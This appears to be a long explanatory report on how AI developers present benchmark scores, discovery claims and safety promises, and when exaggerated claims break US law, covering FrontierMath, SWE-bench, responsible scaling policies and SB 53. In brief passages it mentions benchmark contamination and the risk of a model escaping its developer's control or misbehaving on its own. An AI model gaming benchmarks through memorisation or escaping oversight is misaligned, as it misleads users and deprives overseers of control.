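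Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI concedes that it could have told them an AI company was paying, and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked there, told them it should have pushed harder for openness from the start, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide o3's development, but outsiders could not verify this.

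In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290. The larger set can't explain the whole difference if it included the original 180. A model that solved 25% of those would have solved 45 problems, or about 16% of 290, even if it failed every new one.

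The settings probably explain much of the rest of the difference. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said when he presented the result that it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power to answer. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI therefore disclosed what a careful reader needed, but the higher score got the attention.

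Epoch AI later looked for signs that OpenAI's access had helped its models. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should do better on those than on problems whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems with visible solutions and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those OpenAI could not see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither difference was statistically significant.

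An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did worse on the hardest problems OpenAI could see than on the hardest ones it couldn't. It solved 5 of the 28 visible problems and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The two groups may not be equally difficult, and neither test is evidence about o3. But the tests give no consistent sign that OpenAI's models benefited from access.

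Branford and Kraft call the FrontierMath case a scandal and argue that such a deal undermines trustworthy benchmarking. They are right that secrecy damaged trust, because readers could not ask about a conflict of interest they didn't know about. But a hidden conflict of interest is not evidence that a score is false, and Branford and Kraft acknowledge that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

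OpenAI was more open about possible contamination when it tested Astra's cybersecurity skills. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to older flaws might have affected the results, so it built another version using flaws from the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%.

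The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so we can't tell from the drop exactly how much the models had benefited from earlier exposure. Still, 39% is probably the better guide to how Astra would handle a flaw it had never seen. OpenAI deserves credit for running the second test and publishing the result, but it put the 100% in the first paragraph of its announcement and the 39% in a table near the end.

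Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble a test without using the test itself. Branford and Kraft report that researchers suspect developers of doing this for SWE-bench, which asks models to repair faults in real software. The effect is similar to memorisation but harder to detect, because no training example has to match a test question. Some of this training is legitimate, since practice should make a model better at repairing software. The results become misleading when the model improves much more at SWE-bench than at other programming work.

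SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI helped produce. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

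Flawed tests lower a good model's score, while contamination raises scores. About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, so a model that solved every task correctly might still score only about 84%. A model that has memorised the expected solutions can pass even the flawed tests. Leading developers compete over the last few points before a perfect score, and on such a benchmark those points may reflect memorisation more than skill.

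FrontierMath also had errors, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed them in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Errors like these are a good reason to distrust a ranking based on one benchmark, because a lead of a few points can depend on them. Neither case shows that a developer cheated.

The way researchers select questions can also make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers chose questions that five existing models had failed. Wohnig and colleagues explain why this is unfair to those five. Suppose two models can each solve half of all possible questions, but not the same half. If the test includes only questions that the first model fails and the second solves, the first will score zero and the second 100%, though they are equally able. In the real test, a new model isn't guaranteed to solve the chosen questions,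 but it still has an advantage over the five models used to select them.

### Claims of discovery

Unlike a benchmark score, a claim that an AI made a discovery raises the questions of whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and how much of the work the AI did.

In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil claimed on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, objected that this was a misrepresentation. His site had listed the problems as open because he did not know of any solutions, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post.

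GPT-5 had found several forgotten proofs in the literature, which is useful, but Weil was wrong to call the solutions new. He may have misunderstood what "open" meant on Bloom's site, so the case suggests haste more than deceit. Checking with Bloom before posting would probably have prevented the error.

When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported that the model had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. OpenAI published the proof with an abridged version of the model's reasoning, and named the mathematician Julia Stadlmann, who had recently reduced the limit from 246 to 240. Mathematicians can therefore check whether the proof is correct and whether the result improves on earlier work. Astra's own contribution is harder to judge, because "helped" could mean anything from a small suggestion to almost the whole proof, and the abridged reasoning leaves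 out some of the evidence.

Anthropic faced a dispute over credit in September 2026 after announcing that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Both statements can be true. Claude may have contributed something important to work that was already well advanced, or it may mainly have combined what the group had told it. The group's earlier notes and a full record of its exchanges with Claude would help outsiders judge which is closer to the truth.

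## How do safety promises differ from practice?

AI developers have the best record on safety promises that are easy to keep or that help them sell their products. Their record is weaker on promises that require time or computing power, or that would make them stop while rivals carry on. But outsiders often can't tell whether a company broke a promise or kept it without publishing evidence, so the gap between promise and practice may be smaller than it looks.

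### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of faults, to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. The White House set up no way to check whether they kept these promises.

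*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to check whether companies had kept their eight commitments, using public documents. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

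The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four points), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues put down to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two showed that they had tested for every type of risk the commitments list. For guarding model weights, the average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which must be a mistake. With eleven zeros and nobody above two points out of three, it can't exceed 21%.)

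A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some scores are also too generous. A company whose models produce no images or audio could get all four points for marking such material as AI-generated, which adds 13 percentage points to its total. The scores therefore measure what companies documented better than they measure how carefully the companies worked.

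The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, so a company slightly behind the leader could have released one model after another without the commitments applying to any of them. The September version closed this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best.

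### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent practice and a wider range of it. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades within each area, and averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. These are the overall results and the grades in three of the areas:

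| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |
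| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

Small differences in this table mean very little. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its own table and a C+ in its text. A C+ is worth 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If five experts graded an area and one raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, its overall score would rise by about 0.03, enough for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. But no single reviewer could have produced the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI.

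A more serious objection is that the index depends on what companies choose to disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades are based largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, and that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has difficulty telling poor practice from poor disclosure.

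Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with campaigners. One credits companies for answering the institute's survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company might decline both. If every indicator in an area counted equally, these two would make up only about 3% of the overall score, but the experts chose their own weights.

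The grades also don't certify how safely individual models perform in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns its business readers.

The index's findings about specific practices are more useful than its grades. It found that none of the nine companies had run controlled trials with people to see whether its flagship model helped them do harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI told the institute that its outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This candid answer counted against the company. None of the others disclosed how their outside testing related to internal use, so reviewers could not compare them with OpenAI on this point.

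### Late and missing system cards

A promise to publish is easier to check than most, because anyone can see whether the document exists. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It said it had tested the model for safety and would publish documentation later because the release was experimental. It published the card on April 16 and a fuller technical report in June. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking openness commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but Google said it was keeping them.

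The model was in public use, where a harmful model can do damage even if "experimental" is an accurate label. Labels matter because each company decides for itself which releases need a report. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". It later put some of the model's safety results on a web page. A shorter report is reasonable if a company has already tested a more capable model, but customers had to take OpenAI's word that this release did not need a full one.

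xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published its model card on August 20, six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the omission in public. They worked for xAI's rivals, but anyone could confirm that the card was missing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That may well be true, but nobody outside could judge the results until the card came out. xAI had also missed its own May deadline for the final version of its safety framework, which it published in August.

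These delays of three and six weeks are long in a market where the median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks. A card published six weeks late can still help researchers, but by then many customers will have chosen a model without it. If customers don't wait for a card, a developer loses little by publishing late, and its staff gain time for the launch.

By July 2026, five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had published a safety framework, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not. Frontier developers that operate in California must now publish one by law, so some lapses that would once only have broken a promise may now also break the law.

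### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year into its planned four years. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety. That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. These sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account.

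The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units. The team would then get 20 units, or five a year for four years. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2026, five would be 1% of its computing power, though many people who heard about the pledge probably imagined 20%. OpenAI might also have used computing power for similar research elsewhere in the company. Without published accounts, outsiders can't work out how much of the promise it kept.

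Promises about staff raise a similar problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Only people inside the company can see how much of a team's work continues after a reorganisation, because the work can shrink or continue whether or not the team keeps its name.

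OpenAI does devote substantial compute to some kinds of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. But monitoring models is different from the long-term research OpenAI promised in 2023, and the company added this monitoring after a breach had made the danger obvious.

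### Promises that depend on rivals

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI reserved the right to relax its own rules in response to a competitor. If another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards," the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The reasoning is that once anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI protects fewer people by refusing to give the same help.

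OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. "To avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

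The conditions slow such a race but may not prevent it. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 100, OpenAI might be at 90 when a careless rival releases a model at 30. OpenAI could then drop to any level above 30, as long as it judged that the overall risk would barely change. So could every other company with the same rule. They could all end up just above the careless rival, and if it then dropped to 20, they could follow it down. The main protection against this is the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself judges.

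Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. Under the framework, whenever OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI promises to tell the public when it lowers a requirement because of a rival, but makes no such promise about this routine comparison.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. A reviewer for the 2026 AI Safety Index raised the same objection. The index found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

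Anthropic's retreat attracted the most attention because its pledge had been the best known. Its 2023 policy tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment. Anthropic's notes on the October 2024 version also refer to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

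Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's new policy still promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which currently means one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

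Neither promise applies when the race is close and even one of the leading companies is careless, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. The market already looks much like this, with leads of a few weeks and three of nine developers failing the AI Safety Index, though not all three are near the front. Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead ends when it loses the lead, much as the leader's safety in Armstrong's model depends on the size of its lead.

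Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new version. One was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. Finally, it argued that it might be impossible for any single company to meet the strictest requirements, citing a report by the research institute RAND, which called its own highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

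This explanation depends mostly on competition. Uncertainty about a threshold is a reason for more caution, and Anthropic says it responded by adding safeguards early. A company with no rivals that couldn't yet meet a security standard could wait until it could. Waiting is a problem only if others go ahead, and Anthropic argues that the least careful developers would then set the pace. This is a reasonable fear, but Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected to face this situation, which it concedes in the policy "has not yet arisen".

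In return, Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, to set public safety goals and grade itself on them, and to have an outsider check roughly once a year that it has followed its procedures. Outsiders can at least see whether these documents appear, whereas they could not see the company's private judgment about whether to pause. But none of these promises requires Anthropic to stop anything. A risk report must have an outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information researchers would need to assess the risk. When the policy came out, no Anthropic model required such a review, though the company was already running trial reviews.

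One of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's clause is ten months older, so Anthropic's retreat did not start the trend, though it may have made things worse. By July 8, 2026, Anthropic had revised its policy four more times, and the table of contents of version 3.4 still lists the appendix on competitors.

Companies whose caution depends on what rivals do may sincerely want rules that bind everyone. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards work before passing each new level of capability. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that one aim was to keep cautious companies from losing out commercially. OpenAI also cited its pause in September as proof that it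 would accept such a loss.

### Can an openly revised promise mislead?

Anthropic was open about changing its policy in February 2026. It published the new policy with a change log and an explanation, and it changed the rule before breaking it. It also considered and rejected defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. That would have been more misleading and harder for outsiders to notice.

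The old pledge may have misled people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity points out that the company could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The same writer admits that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not back out of later. Anyone who read the whole policy had fair warning, but most customers and job applicants will have heard only that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

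That impression benefited the company. Anthropic says it hoped its policy would encourage other developers to adopt similar ones, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. A statement of current plans can earn a company the same admiration as an unbreakable pledge. The difference appears only when the pledge starts to restrict what the company does, and by then the company has already benefited from the admiration.

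Anthropic made a smaller revision in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, into force. It narrowed the security part of the standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks in question, which may be correct. But when a company narrows a requirement in the month it first has to meet it, outsiders have little reason to rely on the company's next requirement.

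The policy did, however, affect what Anthropic built, according to the company, which credits it with the filters that now block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The filters do exist. A promise can be useful even if the company may later revise it, as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee.

OpenAI seems to have missed a much softer target. In its 2025 framework, it said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. When OpenAI gave Astra that designation on September 1, 2026, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement, which suggests that the update had not been published, although Constantin had reported two weeks earlier that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI had not promised to publish the update by then, and it did add safeguards for Astra.

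Companies also keep some promises quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The pledge was specific and matched a rival's, and outsiders could easily tell whether the evaluators had arrived.

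### Safetywashing

A developer can also keep a promise to work on safety by relabelling work it would have done anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks make this easy. It measured how closely dozens of chat models' scores on these benchmarks followed their general capability and the computing power used to train them. Scores on many of the benchmarks followed both closely.

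A truthfulness test made up of hard factual questions may mostly measure knowledge. A larger model gives fewer false answers because it has learned more facts, even if its developer has done nothing to make it more honest.

Suppose that, across many models, safety benchmark scores rise by 0.8 points for each extra point of general capability. If a developer's new model is ten points more capable than its last one, its safety score should rise by eight points without any special effort. If the developer announces a nine-point gain, capability explains all but one point of it. If the gain is only five points, the model scores three points lower on safety than its capability would predict, but the developer can still truthfully report its best safety score so far.

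When a benchmark score correlates closely with capability, an improvement is poor evidence of work on safety in particular, although users still benefit from fewer false answers, whatever the reason. Ren and co-authors also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that gave out random scores would measure nothing, yet its scores would have no correlation with capability.

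Reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index used the term more broadly. One complained of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Reviewers also regarded passing the usual safety benchmarks as "basic functionality", and pointed out that companies with strong scores faced lawsuits alleging that their chatbots had contributed to suicides. Their criticism goes further than Ren and co-authors', because even a benchmark that perfectly separates safety from capability can miss harm a product causes in use.

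The index may have the same weakness. Four of its nine indicators for current harms are benchmarks or sets of benchmarks, and the two companies that did best on them, Anthropic and OpenAI, also make some of the most capable models. Some of their advantage may therefore come from having better models rather than from taking more care. Capability can't explain all the differences between companies, since DeepSeek did much worse than Alibaba Cloud, whose results were better than reviewers had expected.

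## When does an exaggerated claim break the law?

In the United States, an exaggerated claim can break the law when it is specific enough to be false or misleading and important enough to affect what people buy. Vague praise is legal, even when it is inflated. Federal agencies have used these rules mainly against small firms that claimed to have AI they did not have. Frontier developers now face state lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a California law concerning what they say about safety.

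### Investors, consumers and puffery

A company that sells shares may not mislead investors about a material fact. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court called a fact material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information. To prove fraud, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must also show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. The SEC can bring some lesser charges for carelessness alone. These rules apply to private companies as well as listed ones.

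A company usually takes less legal risk by saying nothing than by telling a half-truth. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main antifraud rule to sue over pure silence. They can still use it to sue over half-truths, such as when a developer publishes its five best scores out of 20 and implies that they are typical. The rule does little about missing system cards, because a developer that publishes no scores has stayed silent.

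Consumer law is stricter than fraud law in one way, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove intent. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a developer that sincerely believes an untested claim can break consumer law without committing fraud. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

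Puffery is exempt because no reasonable person relies on it, but the words around a boast can turn it into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became misleading when Papa John's used it alongside advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

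### Three sentences from a launch

If a developer announces, "This is our best model yet," the claim is puffery, since "best" could refer to speed, price, programming or conversation. But if the developer puts a table of scores underneath, a court may read the sentence as a summary of those scores, which can be wrong.

When a company reports a real benchmark score but leaves out the settings behind it, the case depends on what readers take the score to mean. Reasonable readers would probably have assumed that the ARC-AGI-3 scores in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra were obtained under similar conditions, and OpenAI's footnote only partly corrected this. The FTC has long held that fine print doesn't cure a misleading headline.

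OpenAI would have a decent defence. Astra also led on equal terms, so a court would have to ask whether anyone would have acted differently if they had known that its lead over Claude Opus 5 was about 32 points instead of 70. A software company choosing between the two models might well have bought Astra either way. The case against OpenAI would be stronger if the settings had changed which model came out ahead.

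In the last sentence, the developer claims that before release it tested whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If nobody ran the test, the claim is false, and a hospital or government buyer could easily show that it cared whether the test was done. The case is harder if the developer tested an earlier checkpoint and writes that it tested "the model". That is misleading if the two versions differ in a way that matters, but outsiders can seldom tell whether they do.

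### What agencies have punished so far

The SEC and the FTC describe these cases in their orders, complaints and announcements:

| Company or person | Claim | What the agency alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, March 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have this capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (SEC, March 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered expert AI-driven forecasts | Both claims were false or misleading | $175,000 penalty |
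| Presto Automation (SEC, January 2025) | Its drive-through system removed the need for staff to take orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | Order to stop; no penalty |
| Albert Saniger, founder of Nate (SEC and Justice Department, April 2025) | His shopping app used AI to complete purchases | Contractors completed them by hand | Civil and criminal fraud charges |
| Workado (FTC, April 2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | Order to have evidence for future claims; no penalty |

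Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Presto, a restaurant technology company listed on Nasdaq, had also failed to disclose that its first systems ran on another company's technology. The SEC considered Presto's cooperation and poor finances when it decided not to impose a fine.

Saniger's case is the most serious. Prosecutors alleged that he raised more than $42 million while the app's true automation rate was effectively zero, and that he restricted employees' access to the figures and called them a trade secret. If so, he knew the truth and hid it, which makes fraud much easier to prove than against a developer that believed its own inflated score. The two criminal counts in the indictment are still only accusations. Each carries up to 20 years in prison.

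The FTC's case against Workado is the closest parallel to a benchmark dispute. A teacher who used Workado's detector on 100 essays would have expected about two errors, but at 53% accuracy would have got 47, hardly better than tossing a coin. The FTC alleged that Workado had developed the tool for academic writing but sold it for all kinds of text. A frontier developer makes the same mistake when it presents a score on one narrow test as proof of general skill, though the gap between claimed and actual performance is usually smaller.

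Workado paid nothing because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the agency's order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also removed one of the agency's main ways of recovering customers' money. A company may therefore face little more than an order to stop the first time it exaggerates.

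None of these firms was a frontier developer. The agencies could check whether the product used AI at all, whether people were doing the work, or whether the accuracy was close to the advertised figure. Disputes over frontier models tend to be about the choice of harness, the version tested or the meaning of "discovery", and experts can disagree about these in good faith. That makes enforcement harder, which is one reason the lack of penalties does not prove that frontier developers' claims are accurate.

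### California's rule on safety claims

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from these models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

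The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Of the three sample sentences, only the false claim about a biological weapons test clearly falls under this rule. The other two inflate a programming score and falsely claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

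A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect a developer whose careful tests missed a rare danger, but it might not protect one that sincerely called its model safe without testing it.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. It applies only to developers above the revenue threshold, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. At its October 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic earned $1 million about every six and a half minutes. Fines for several violations would add up to more, but the total would still be small next to the value of launching ahead of a rival. A developer might care more about the publicity, or about having to hand over documents, than about the fine.

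In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made an early allegation under SB 53 about OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. As a precaution, OpenAI had chosen to treat the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so OpenAI could have broken the law even if every sentence in its system card was true.

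OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined strong cybersecurity skills with the ability to act on its own for long periods, which its tests had not found in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not comment on any investigation, and no penalty has become public.

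OpenAI's reading may be what its staff intended, but companies write their own frameworks and benefit when a passage is ambiguous. If two readings are reasonable, the company can claim in good faith that it followed either one. SB 53 may therefore give developers a reason to write vaguer promises. The attorney general could reduce that incentive by asking how staff understood the passage before the launch. Internal messages from that time would be better evidence than an explanation the company gave after a complaint.

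### The cases against frontier developers

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state brought ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. OpenAI has millions of users in Florida, so the total could be large if a court counted each misled user as a separate violation.

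The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) blames the alleged harm on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". It objects to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and to advertisements that show ChatGPT doing complex tasks without mentioning that it makes mistakes. To show that the product is unreliable, it cites an international study that found errors in around 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events.

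OpenAI could call Altman's phrase puffery, since nobody literally expects a team of experts, and it can point to the notice in ChatGPT that the chatbot makes mistakes. The 45% figure covers several chatbots and only news questions, so it doesn't measure how GPT-5 handles science or mathematics. Florida could target a more testable claim, OpenAI's statement that its ChatGPT agent beat people "by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks. A court could ask which tasks and people OpenAI meant.

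Florida also accuses OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o's launch to beat Google, and Altman of personally overruling safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If Florida can prove this from internal records, they would be much more direct evidence that a rival's plans shortened the testing than the anonymous accounts of that launch. For now, the state alleges everything except OpenAI's public statements "upon information and belief", meaning it believes these claims but has no first-hand knowledge of them.

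On October 14, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis summarise in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026). The states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

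Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also claim OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI plainly does test its models, so the states will have to show what it led people to believe about those tests and how they fell short. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Most of the alleged harm concerns teenagers, medical advice and suicide, so even a complete victory for the states might provide little evidence of how competition affects tests for catastrophic risk.

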